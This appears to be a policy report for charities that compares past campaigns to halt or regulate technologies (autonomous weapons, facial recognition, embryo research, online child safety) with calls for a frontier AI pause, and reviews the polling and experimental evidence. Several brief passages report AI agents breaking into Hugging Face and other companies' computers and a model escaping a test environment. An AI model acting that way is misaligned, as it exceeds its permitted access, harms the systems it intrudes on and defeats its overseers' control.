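The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where talks on mines had stalled thirty years earlier, was meant to produce binding rules on killer robots. Its 128 member states still decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without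 Binding Agreement*. On 21 November, governments settled for two more years of work on an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The News International reported that Human Rights Watch accused governments of "pushing the can down the road". All three have a point. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, which is progress after thirteen years, but armies have bought and used more autonomous systems in the meantime.

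Campaigners could copy the landmine treaty and negotiate outside the convention. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for that, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. The resulting treaty might have 100 members but not restrict the American, Russian or Israeli armed forces. It could still make these weapons less respectable, as the mine ban did even among countries that never joined. Supporters of an AI treaty would face the same choice between including the main powers and agreeing on strong restrictions.

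### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people in a public place with those of people the police want to find. Campaigners had good technical evidence against it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The same year, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's system, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Civil liberties groups in the United States and Britain called for police to stop using the technology, and San Francisco banned its own departments from using it in May 2019.

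The companies acted in June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business, Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police forces until there was a national law, and Amazon stopped offering its system to the police for a year, a pause it later extended indefinitely. The protests over Floyd's murder explain the timing, but the companies could respond so quickly because campaigners had already spent two years asking them to stop selling the technology to police.

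Police forces bought facial recognition from other companies. Virginia and New Orleans relaxed their bans in 2022, after a rise in violent crime. In Britain, the campaign group Liberty helped Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, win a case against South Wales Police in August 2020. The Court of Appeal found the force's use of the technology unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policies and later resumed using it. In January 2026 the Home Office announced that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act has banned police use of live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searching for missing people and preventing a terrorist attack.

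Any effective halt would also have a downside. London's Metropolitan Police reported more than 900 arrests with the help of facial recognition in the year to September 2025, after scanning over three million faces. Without it, some of those suspects would have stayed free, though officers would have found others by ordinary means. Campaigners for a ban have to argue that its benefits outweigh this loss, and some do.

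### Testing frontier AI against the conditions for success

Campaigners often say a halt is more likely when people can define the technology, few producers make it, its victims are visible, governments support the halt and compliance is easy to check. The five campaigns met these conditions to different degrees.

| Technology | Clear definition | Few producers | Visible victims | Allied governments | Easy to check | Result |
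|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Treaty, now losing some members |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes, until gene editing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No commercial crops in Britain, and a four-year stop to EU approvals |
| Gene drives | Yes | Yes | No | Some | Partly | No global moratorium |
| Autonomous weapons | Disputed | No | Few | Many, but not the main military powers | No | No treaty after 13 years |
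| Police facial recognition | Yes | No | Yes | Some cities and the EU | Partly | Local bans, with use growing in Britain |
| Frontier AI | Disputed | Yes, for now | Not of the worst danger | Some, but not the United States or China | Untested | |

Comparing these five cases can suggest questions but can't prove what causes success. The cases are all well known, and forgotten campaigns might look quite different. The comparison also lacks a group of similar technologies that nobody tried to stop. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so five cases are too few to show which conditions matter.

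Past campaigns suggest that a technology doesn't need to have few producers for a campaign against it to succeed. About 50 countries had made landmines, yet the landmine campaign was the most successful. Gene drives had very few developers, and governments still rejected a moratorium. Having few producers helps only if someone can stop all of them and no one can replace them. The pauses by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had little effect on the police because other companies could still supply them with facial recognition. Frontier AI would be easier to restrict in this way, because it depends on specialised chips and only one company supplies the machines to make them. Restricting it would become harder if developers learned to match today's models with far fewer chips.

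Campaigners against GM crops also did not need visible victims, since nobody could point to a person whom GM food had harmed. Such victims may matter more when opponents of a halt can point to victims too. The strongest opponents of a moratorium on gene drives could point to children dying of malaria, whereas only soldiers were asking for landmines. Frontier AI has victims of fraud and sexual deepfakes, whom charities know well, but a general pause would not necessarily help them. Loss of control of AI, the danger that leads many people to want a pause, has led to intrusions into companies' computers but has not put anyone in hospital. Patients who hope for new medicines would be visible opponents of a pause.

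Governments that sided with the charities made a difference in both campaigns that achieved a lasting halt. Canada could offer a treaty without American permission because a country that gives up landmines stops its own farmers from losing their legs, even if other countries keep their mines. EU rules let five European governments block GM approvals. The governments behind the Finnish and Norwegian call have no such power over companies in California or China, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show how little 100 countries can do when the main powers refuse.

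Compliance with a ban is easier to check when the banned object is physical. An inspector can count mines as soldiers destroy them, and a laboratory can detect foreign genes in a bag of maize. An autonomous weapon may look exactly like a drone that a soldier controls, because the difference lies in software that an engineer can change after the inspector leaves. Frontier AI is also software, but training it takes buildings full of chips, which are hard to hide. A pause on training would therefore be easier to check than a ban on running existing models, though no government has tried either on this scale.

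The campaigns suggest that success also depends on how much people have to give up. Generals could manage without mines, and British supermarkets could buy ordinary soya. But the United States and China regard frontier AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and many charities use AI themselves. Unlike a mine, which does one job, the same AI model can translate a leaflet for a refugee and write a fraudster's email. European legislators faced a similar difficulty with facial recognition, and they banned most live police use while leaving other uses legal.

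Campaigners for a pause also have less time. The landmine campaign took five years to get a treaty, which was quick, and the farm-scale evaluations needed three growing seasons. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only three years and four months after GPT-4 was released in March 2023. If negotiators took five years over an AI treaty, the definitions they began with would probably describe models that nobody used any more. They would need to let an expert body update the definitions without reopening the treaty, and a charity that supports a moratorium could ask for that in its first letter to ministers.

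## What happened when charities sought permission or rules instead

British medical charities asked the government to permit embryo research that others wanted to stop, and children's charities asked for rules on the internet. In 2026 the children's charities also had to decide whether they wanted a ban, and their disagreement is the closest precedent for the dispute about AI.

### Hybrid embryos

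Scientists make the hybrid embryo that researchers most wanted by replacing the nucleus of an animal's egg with one from a human cell. Stem cells from the embryo might show how the cell donor's disease develops. Researchers turned to animal eggs because few women donate eggs. In late 2006 the British government proposed a ban on making such embryos.

The following year, 223 research charities and patient groups wrote to Tony Blair in support of the research, according to The Scientist's *Groups unite to oppose UK hybrid ban*. Two representative bodies also gave evidence to a committee of MPs: the Association of Medical Research Charities, which had 112 members, and the Genetic Interest Group, which had more than 130. Both existed because of medical research, so they had a good claim to speak for their members on it. The Genetic Interest Group argued that the research "should be examined for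 its potential before it is closed", but did not promise a cure.

Ministers changed their minds, and their bill allowed hybrid embryos under licence. According to a briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, the fertility regulator would license only research it considered necessary and desirable. Scientists could not let the embryos develop beyond 14 days.

Cardinal Keith O'Brien, the leader of Scotland's Roman Catholics, called the bill "monstrous", Times Higher Education's *Scientist keen to dispel fears of hybrid embryos* reported. Other critics attacked the science. One memorandum in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Select Committee on Science and Technology Written Evidence* said that laboratories had been trying to derive stem cells from such hybrids for at least eight years and had reported success only once.

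Both sides cited public opinion. The Royal Society quoted surveys in which 70 and 79 per cent supported research on human embryos to find treatments. The Labour MP David Taylor (2008) quoted a poll in a parliamentary motion in which 60 per cent opposed creating animal-human embryos and 33 per cent approved. Both results could be right, because the Royal Society's surveys mentioned treatments and the poll Taylor quoted mentioned animals.

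In May 2008 MPs backed research using hybrid embryos by 336 votes to 176, according to King's College London's *MPs back hybrid embryo research* (2008). The parties let them vote as they wished. Gordon Brown and David Cameron, who each had a seriously ill or disabled son, voted in favour, while three Catholic ministers voted against.

Very little research followed. According to *Cloned human-animal hybrid embryos*, a critical briefing by Human Genetics Alert, Japanese scientists had already found a way to turn skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, and Ian Wilmut's group, one of the first to propose hybrids, switched to that method. The regulator licensed three groups to make hybrids, but by January 2009 funders had rejected applications from two of them. No treatment has come from the work.

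The critics were therefore right to doubt the science. The charities' case still holds, because they had asked Parliament to keep an option open and nobody knew in 2007 which method would work. But some charities had raised hopes. In Science Media Centre's *leading scientists and medical charities speak out as the HFE Bill returns* (2008), the Parkinson's Disease Society's research director suggested that stem cell therapy might ultimately offer a cure. A charity that asks for an AI pause to exempt drug discovery could make the same mistake if it promises patients new drugs.

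### Mitochondrial donation

The 2008 Act also let ministers later permit a treatment for mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can kill a child in infancy. In the treatment, called mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, usually after fertilisation, into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and no nucleus.

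Patient charities campaigned for the regulations that would allow mitochondrial donation. They included the Muscular Dystrophy Campaign and the Lily Foundation, which Liz Curtis set up after her baby daughter died of mitochondrial disease. They brought affected families to meet MPs and give first-hand accounts that a scientific review could not provide. The Wellcome Trust, a charity that funded the research in Newcastle, also supported the regulations. The Church of England thought the vote premature, and Catholic bishops objected to the destruction of embryos. In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48.

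The Newcastle clinic received its licence in 2017, and the regulator has to approve each patient. In July 2025 the team reported that seven of the 22 women who had begun treatment had given birth to eight babies. The babies were healthy, though three carried some faulty mitochondrial DNA, at levels their doctors thought too low to cause disease.

Eight young children can't prove that the treatment is safe over a lifetime. Approving patients individually limits how many people a mistake could harm, but it takes time. A woman who was 38 when Parliament voted was 40 when the clinic got its licence, and fertility treatment often fails at that age.

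### The Children's Code

Companies could offer children almost anything online until Parliament made rules. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, founded the 5Rights Foundation to campaign for children's rights online. In 2017, while peers were debating a data protection bill, she and members of different parties proposed a duty to design online services with children in mind. The government accepted a version of it, and the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner, who regulates the use of personal data, to write what became the Children's Code.

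The code has 15 standards. For example, services that children are likely to use should set privacy to high and turn off location tracking unless there is a good reason not to. Companies had until September 2021 to comply. That summer Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay for teenagers, and TikTok stopped sending younger teenagers notifications late in the evening. The companies seldom credited the code, but several of them acted within weeks of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

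Enforcement has been less impressive. In 2023 the commissioner fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, including that of under-13s who were on the app without their parents' consent. The misuse happened before companies had to follow the code, so the fine is weak evidence about the code itself. Rules can also fail even when companies already claim to follow them. The NSPCC, a children's charity, estimated in *Government must stand up to big tech* that enforcing existing age limits would protect 2.5 million children under 13.

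### The Online Safety Act 2023

The NSPCC launched a campaign in 2018 for an independent regulator that could make social media companies protect children. It could draw on evidence from calls to its helpline, Childline. Bereaved parents also supplied evidence. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm. In 2022 a coroner found that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Her family had set up a suicide prevention charity, the Molly Rose Foundation, and her father, Ian Russell, became one of the best-known campaigners for the law.

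The campaigners also got particular clauses changed. In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs backed an amendment, supported by the NSPCC, to make senior managers criminally liable for some failures to protect children, and ministers gave way. Bereaved parents had struggled to get data about their children's accounts from the platforms. Working with Kidron, they won a power for the regulator, Ofcom, to demand such data when a coroner asks for it.

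The Act became law in October 2023, but its duties on illegal content took effect only in March 2025. Since July 2025, platforms that allow pornography have had to use effective age checks. *Proposals to ban social media for children* (Woodhouse, Zayed and Lalic, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, lists the first fines: £1.05 million for a company with 18 pornography sites, £55,000 for a "nudification" site and £20,000 for the message board 4chan. None of those fined is a large social network. Ofcom was also investigating a suicide forum that it believed British users could still reach, although the forum had blocked British internet addresses.

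In November 2026 Ofcom tightened its rules on child abuse images, and one of its directors said "we are not satisfied that enough is being done", according to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*. Eight years after the NSPCC launched its campaign, the companies have legal duties and Ofcom can fine them, but children still see much of what the campaigners wanted to stop.

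### Whether to ban under-16s from social media

Australia banned under-16s from holding accounts on large social media platforms in December 2025. The following month, Lord Nash, a Conservative former schools minister, asked the House of Lords to do the same in Britain, and children's campaigners took different sides.

Molly Rose Foundation's *Joint statement from children’s and online safety organisations, experts and bereaved families* (2026) opposed a blanket ban. Its 42 signatories included the NSPCC, 5Rights, Childnet and the Internet Watch Foundation. Some signatories overlap, since the UK Safer Internet Centre signed alongside the three organisations that run it.

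The signatories argued that a ban would give parents a false sense of safety while children, and the people who threaten them, moved elsewhere online. They also warned that teenagers would meet the dangers all at once when they turned 16, and that gay and neurodivergent children could lose friends, advice and a route to Childline. They wanted companies to keep under-13s off social media and then set each platform's age limit according to its risks. Girlguiding did not sign, but its chief executive thought a ban might suggest that young people were the problem (Girlguiding, 2026). Barnardo's, another large children's charity, welcomed the government's consultation but did not call for a ban that day (*Under-16s social media ban consultation*, 2026).

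On the other side, 26 people from 13 organisations supported Parentkind's *Social Media Ban Joint Letter* (2026). Fox's *Hugh Grant supports social media ban for under-16s* lists among its backers the parents' website Mumsnet and Esther Ghey, whose daughter Brianna was murdered by two teenagers. They argued that parents can't keep their children off social media alone when every other child has an account, and that one clear age limit would help them most. They quoted a poll in which 93 per cent of parents considered social media harmful to children. The poll is evidence that parents are worried, but a worried parent could still prefer the NSPCC's remedy.

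People with similar experiences or affiliations took different sides. Both documents had bereaved parents among their signatories. Kidron said she would vote for the ban, while the foundation she had created signed the statement against a ban.

The Lords backed Nash's proposed social media ban for under-16s by 261 votes to 150 (UK Parliament, *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, 2026). MPs rejected his version by 307 to 173 but gave ministers power to impose restrictions (Newswav, *Social media ban for under 16s rejected after Commons vote*).

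The NSPCC had meanwhile ranked its options, preferring strict duties on companies to a ban, and a ban to no change. In May it joined the Molly Rose Foundation, three other groups and Smartphone Free Childhood, which wanted a ban, in a letter to the prime minister. They asked that platforms prove they are safe before children may use them, as Manx Radio's *Social media firms need to prove platforms are safe* reported. The groups could agree on this requirement even though they disagreed about a ban. A charity could take the same approach to AI by saying it prefers enforceable safety tests to a pause, and a pause to no action.

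On 15 June the government announced a ban on under-16s using platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, but not messaging services such as WhatsApp. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) cited more than 116,000 consultation responses and the support of nine in ten parents. Anyone could respond to the consultation, so that proportion may not hold among all parents. Amnesty International's *UK* (2026) called the ban "the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription", because the platforms would remain unsafe by design.

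The charities that had opposed a ban lost the main argument but got some of what they had asked for. The government also decided to restrict livestreaming and contact from strangers on a wider range of services, including games, and to keep these features off by default for older teenagers, so that nobody would face a "cliff-edge" on turning 16. The January statement had used the same term. This suggests that ministers still listened to the charities about the details of the ban, though it doesn't prove that the charities caused the change. AI chatbots that simulate a romantic partner will have a minimum age of 18.

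The ban was not yet in force in late November. Ofcom had identified four reliable ways to check that someone is 16, and the government still intended to publish the first regulations before the end of the year, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods*. Ministers expect the ban to start in spring 2027.

### How a campaign for rules works

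Charities in these campaigns began with evidence that officials did not have. The NSPCC reported that Childline gave more than 3,300 counselling sessions about online problems in a year. Such records can show that children are being hurt, and often how, but they seldom show which remedy would work. The NSPCC and Esther Ghey both understood the harm but reached different conclusions about the remedy.

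Next, somebody has to turn the complaint into words that a court could apply. Suppose a children's charity found that chatbots were giving dangerous answers to suicidal teenagers. It might propose this clause:

> A provider must not offer a conversational AI service to anyone under 18 unless Ofcom has certified that the service directs users who mention suicide to human help.

A lawyer would ask whether this covers a homework tutor, and an engineer would ask how often the service may fail the test. The charity is better off hearing those questions before a minister does. Mishcon de Reya's *Will the proposed social media ban for under 16s work?* (2026) pointed out that Nash's amendment was broad enough to cover WhatsApp and the social features of many games. The government's version excluded messaging.

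The charity then needs allies in Parliament. Kidron could propose amendments herself, and the revolt by Conservative MPs threatened the government with defeat. Having allies in several parties also helps a charity stay independent of any one of them. It helps if a suitable bill is already going through Parliament, because adding a clause to it avoids the need for a separate law. The duty behind the Children's Code became law this way.

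After the law passes, the charity has to keep checking that companies comply. In October 2021, a month after the code's deadline, 5Rights sent the Information Commissioner examples of services that it believed were breaking the rules. A small charity could open a test account each year and record what the service offers to a 14-year-old. Funders may find this less exciting than a campaign, but the charity may be the only one checking.

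### Rules and halts compared

| Measure | Campaign or first legal step | Law or decision | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial donation | 2008, power to permit it | 2015 | Clinic licensed in 2017, births reported in 2025 |
| Children's Code | 2017, Lords amendment | 2018 | Companies had to comply from 2021 |
| Online Safety Act | 2018, NSPCC campaign | 2023 | Main duties from 2025 |
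| Under-16 social media ban | 2025, petition debated by MPs | 2026 | Expected in spring 2027 |

If the government keeps to its timetable, the social media ban for under-16s will take about two years, compared with seven for the Online Safety Act. A ban is easier to explain, but ministers could move quickly because the slower campaign had already produced a regulator, a set of age checks and an Act to amend. National Law Review's *UK Prime Minister Announces “World-Leading” Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026) explains that Parliament added the new power to the Online Safety Act. A government that announced an AI pause now would have no comparable system of inspectors and fines to enforce it.

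Bans are not necessarily easier to enforce either. Australian platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first days of that country's ban. British law firms have since given different figures for the share of Australian under-16s still using social media. The figure is more than 80 per cent in Mondaq's *The latest on the UK’s under-16s social media ban* and 60 per cent in Crown's *U.K. Government To Ban Under-16s From Social Media* (2026). Weightmans' *Social Media Ban* (2026) reports that about 50 per cent have access to at least one banned platform. These figures probably come from different surveys and definitions, so none should be quoted alone, but they all suggest that many children got round the ban. In Britain, 34 per cent of children aged 8 to 15 already had a profile with a stated age of at least 16, according to Ofcom research cited by Woodhouse and colleagues, so a ban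 that relied on stated ages would miss them.

Inspectors enforcing an AI pause would have to watch a few companies instead of millions of teenagers, but Britain has no power over what those companies train in California.

Asking for rules usually takes more expertise than asking for a halt. A charity can ask for a halt by explaining the danger and what would end the halt, but to ask for rules it has to know which feature does the damage and what a company could do instead. Police chiefs and the National Crime Agency asked for rules in NPCC's *Under-16s’ access to social media* (2026). They opposed a ban based on app names and wanted restrictions on the features that help criminals reach children, wherever those features appear, including in AI chatbots. A children's charity may be able to identify such features in a chatbot, but very few charities could write a containment test for a frontier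 model without a specialist partner.

A charity that asks for rules also risks helping to approve something harmful. Parents may trust a platform more because the NSPCC helped to write the law it follows. Embryo research law limited this risk by requiring a licence for each project or patient, so the regulator could refuse the next licence if the last case went badly. A charity that supports safety rules for AI can protect itself by saying what would make it withdraw its support, such as a certified model becoming the next to escape from a test environment.

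### Whether rules come too late

People who want AI development halted argue that technology changes faster than legislators can write rules. The history of the Online Safety Act supports their argument. Its main duties took effect about seven years after the NSPCC launched its campaign. Campaigners designed the act around people posting things that other people see, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while the bill was still in Parliament. In 2026 Ofcom's policy director for child safety said the changes since then, including new risks from AI, were "not fully encompassed within the act", according to Biometric Update's *UK online safety debate turns to who enforces age restrictions*.

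British clinics could not legally offer mitochondrial donation until Parliament permitted it in 2015, seven years after creating the power to do so. Embryo researchers have to wait for the law, so a slow Parliament delays treatment for patients, whereas internet companies could go ahead until a law stopped them, and children were harmed in the meantime. Frontier AI is at present much closer to the internet. A charity that wants rules but fears they will come too late could therefore ask for a licensing system, under which developers need permission before they train or release a model above some threshold. This would work as a pause until the first licences were ready, and the charity should be willing to say so.

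Legislators can also make rules quicker to change. Parliament let ministers set the details of the social media ban through regulations, and the six groups that wrote to the prime minister in May wanted new rules to cover risky features that don't exist yet. But MPs get less opportunity to examine each change made through regulations, and a later government could use the same power to weaken the rules.

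Even quick rules can come too late if they are made only after harm has occurred. The online safety campaigns depended on casework, inquests and grieving parents, so children had to be hurt before Parliament acted. Lawmakers could still act afterwards, but they would not have that chance if people permanently lost control of an AI system. A charity worried about that danger would need evidence from tests and near misses, such as the intrusions of summer 2026, and would have to persuade ministers to act on it before anyone had died.

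## What a public position achieves and what it can cost

The closest precedent for a charity asked to support an AI pause is the March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories got a great deal of attention, but they didn't get the six-month halt they wanted on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted more than 30,000 signatories to the pause letter in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). Soon after the letter came out, a former Google employee who had signed it put the number at about 50,000 in The Conversation. The higher figure probably included names that FLI had not yet checked. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping.

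No developer announced that it would comply. Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom", and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. No company released a model clearly more powerful than GPT-4 in those six months, but Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

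The letter did better at getting people to talk. Early in 2023, arguing for a slowdown was "practically taboo" in the technology industry, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded. In *The Pause Letter*, an FLI article marking the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) recalled that it made headlines around the world.

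Public concern about AI also grew. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. The letter and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, and ChatGPT had been released only two weeks before the first, so it is impossible to say how much of the 14-point rise came from the letter.

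FLI lists several political developments that followed the letter, including hearings in the US Congress, meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI Act, but it does not claim that the letter caused them. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so Europe would have had a law in any case. The clearest link is a statement by twelve members of the European Parliament in April 2023. They referred to the letter, said they shared some of its concerns but not its more alarmist claims, and called for a global summit on AI. Britain held one that November, though possibly for other reasons.

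Even the signatories disagreed about what the letter achieved. Stuart Russell said that governments had finally "returned to the office" and read the warning. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that there had been talk and photo opportunities but not enough action, and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Before signing a similar letter, a charity should decide whether prompting discussion would be enough or whether it wants action, such as new laws.

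### Whether the statements of 2025 and 2026 had an effect

No study appears to have measured what the statements of 2025 and 2026 achieved. Their organisers can report signatures and press coverage, but those show only what campaigners did and how editors responded. Pollsters would need to ask the same question before and after a statement to show a change in opinion.

Quinnipiac University happened to poll Americans about AI before and after the intrusions and warnings of summer 2026. In March 2026, 55 per cent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the next survey, the figure was 53 per cent, as Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September. The publicity hardly changed the answer. However, the question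 was about daily life, and people could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to harm them day to day.

British opinion has also changed slowly. King's College London (2026) found that in June 2026, 52 per cent of UK adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48 per cent in October 2023. The latest survey included 2,055 people. If the earlier one was a similar size, the rise is only just larger than chance would normally produce.

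LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four British adults said recent warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. People often misreport their own habits, and those warnings came mostly from AI researchers, so a charity can't assume that its own statement would have the same effect.

Policy changes are the hardest to attribute. By early December 2026, no government had imposed the moratorium that civil society groups requested in a joint statement in September. Sanders and Casar had proposed their bill to pause advanced AI before that statement appeared. OpenAI paused some training in September, but this followed security incidents and a legal challenge from Florida, so campaigners can't confidently claim credit.

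### What the polls asked

In the Opinium poll that LBC published in September 2026, 37 per cent of UK adults wanted development of the most powerful AI systems paused until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18 per cent wanted it stopped altogether. In total, 55 per cent wanted at least a pause, while 69 per cent wanted more regulation and 6 per cent wanted less. LBC's report gave neither the sample size nor the full question, and both matter when a charity quotes a figure to a minister.

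American polls from about the same time show how much the wording of the question matters. The research firm Public First, surveying 2,064 adults for Politico, asked them to choose between pausing, because AI is already good enough, and continuing, for the sake of large benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 48 per cent wanted a pause. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian account of the same research in six countries, put support at 51 per cent in Britain and 45 per cent in Germany.

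Other pollsters asked people only whether they agreed with a pause. More than two thirds of likely US voters supported the Sanders and Casar proposal in a Data for Progress survey, according to Common Dreams. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe.

| Survey of Americans | How people could answer | Support for a halt |
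|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options on pace, including slowing down | 30% |
| Public First, September 2026, in The Blaze | Pause, continue or don't know | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | For or against a pause until AI is proven safe | Just under 67% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026, in Common Dreams | For or against a specific proposal | More than 67% |

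The surveys differ in other ways, but the pattern makes sense. In Quinnipiac's survey, 47 per cent chose to slow down, and many of them would presumably have chosen a pause if it had been the only cautious answer. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them. A campaigner who quotes the two-thirds figure and an opponent who quotes the 30 per cent could both be accurate.

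CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, very few of whom wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. They may want China to slow down more, or the survey may not have made them choose between slowing down and staying ahead. A charity that asks for a slowdown will have to make that choice, because a minister's first objection will probably be about China.

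Safety rules have broader support. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed them. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for such standards, but Quinnipiac, which doesn't, got a similar result.

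### Why a poll is not a mandate

A charity that finds most of the public in favour of a pause knows it would not be alone in supporting one, but it still does not know what its own beneficiaries want. If one adult in a hundred used its services, a survey of 2,000 adults would include only about 20 of them, giving a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. If 55 per cent of that group favoured a pause, the true figure among beneficiaries could be anywhere from 33 to 77 per cent.

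The charity may also serve people whose views differ from the average. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, but the share was about three quarters among Democrats and only about half among Republicans. People under 30 were more worried than people over 60, so a youth charity and a charity for older people could be serving people with different levels of concern.

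None of these pollsters asked whether charities should campaign for a pause. Someone may want OpenAI to stop training larger models and still be annoyed that their local hospice spent money campaigning for it. Charities also sometimes have to defend people most of the public dislikes, so a board that followed polls when they were favourable would find it awkward to ignore them later.

### Experiments on trust and campaign messages

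The best-known experiment on how taking a public position affects trust examined the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang described it in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). More than 4,000 Americans took part, and a randomly chosen group read about the endorsement. Trump supporters in that group trusted the journal much less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines when offered them. They also lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

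Calling for a pause should do a charity less damage than endorsing a candidate, which it can't lawfully do. John Kotcher and colleagues tested something closer to what a charity might do in an earlier experiment, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 Americans one of several Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist. Some posts only reported a finding, while others called for action. The scientist lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. People seem to tolerate advocacy in general, but not necessarily advocacy for a particular policy they dislike. On that evidence, a charity would take a greater risk by demanding a moratorium than by asking ministers to take AI risks seriously.

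Critics fear that campaigning about extinction risk distracts people from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read news headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence that hearing about one kind of risk needn't reduce people's concern about the other, though a charity may still not have time to raise both with a minister.

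A moderate charity may also worry about sharing a cause with militant campaigners. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found across six experiments with 3,399 people that protesters who blocked traffic or damaged property lost public support, mostly because onlookers found it harder to identify with them. But Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in two experiments with 2,772 people that a group with radical tactics made a moderate group in the same movement seem more reasonable and increased support for it.

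Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in November 2022, when the protest group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which had not taken part. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. The study had no comparison group of people unexposed to the protests, so other news could explain part of the change.

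On this evidence, a charity asking for safety tests might benefit from louder groups demanding an immediate halt, as long as the public can tell them apart. Signing the same letter as those groups makes it harder for the public to do so.

### Whether donors leave

No experiment appears to have tested how donors react when a service charity takes a position on AI. Two controversies suggest that the reaction depends on how closely the issue relates to the charity's work.

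In July 2021 the politician Nigel Farage accused the Royal National Lifeboat Institution (RNLI) of running a taxi service for migrants in the English Channel. The charity publicly defended the work its donors fund, replying that it rescues anyone in danger at sea. It received more than £200,000 in online donations in one day, roughly thirty times the usual amount.

By contrast, contributions to Susan G. Komen, an American breast cancer charity, fell by 22 per cent in its financial year to March 2013. Early in 2012 it had decided to stop most of its grants to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions as well as breast examinations. Komen said it was applying a new rule about organisations under investigation, while critics said it had given in to opponents of abortion. It reversed the decision within days, and so offended people on both sides. The dispute is the most likely cause of the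 fall, but other things may have contributed.

Even a small reaction from donors can cost a charity more than the campaign itself. Suppose a charity has 10,000 donors who each give £10 a month, 30 per cent of them oppose an AI pause, and one in twenty of those opponents cancels. The charity loses 150 donors and £18,000 a year. Supporters of a pause could make up the difference, but only if they increase their gifts, and people who agree with a charity have less reason to contact it than people who feel betrayed. These figures are invented, but a charity could get better ones by surveying a few hundred randomly chosen donors before it takes a position.

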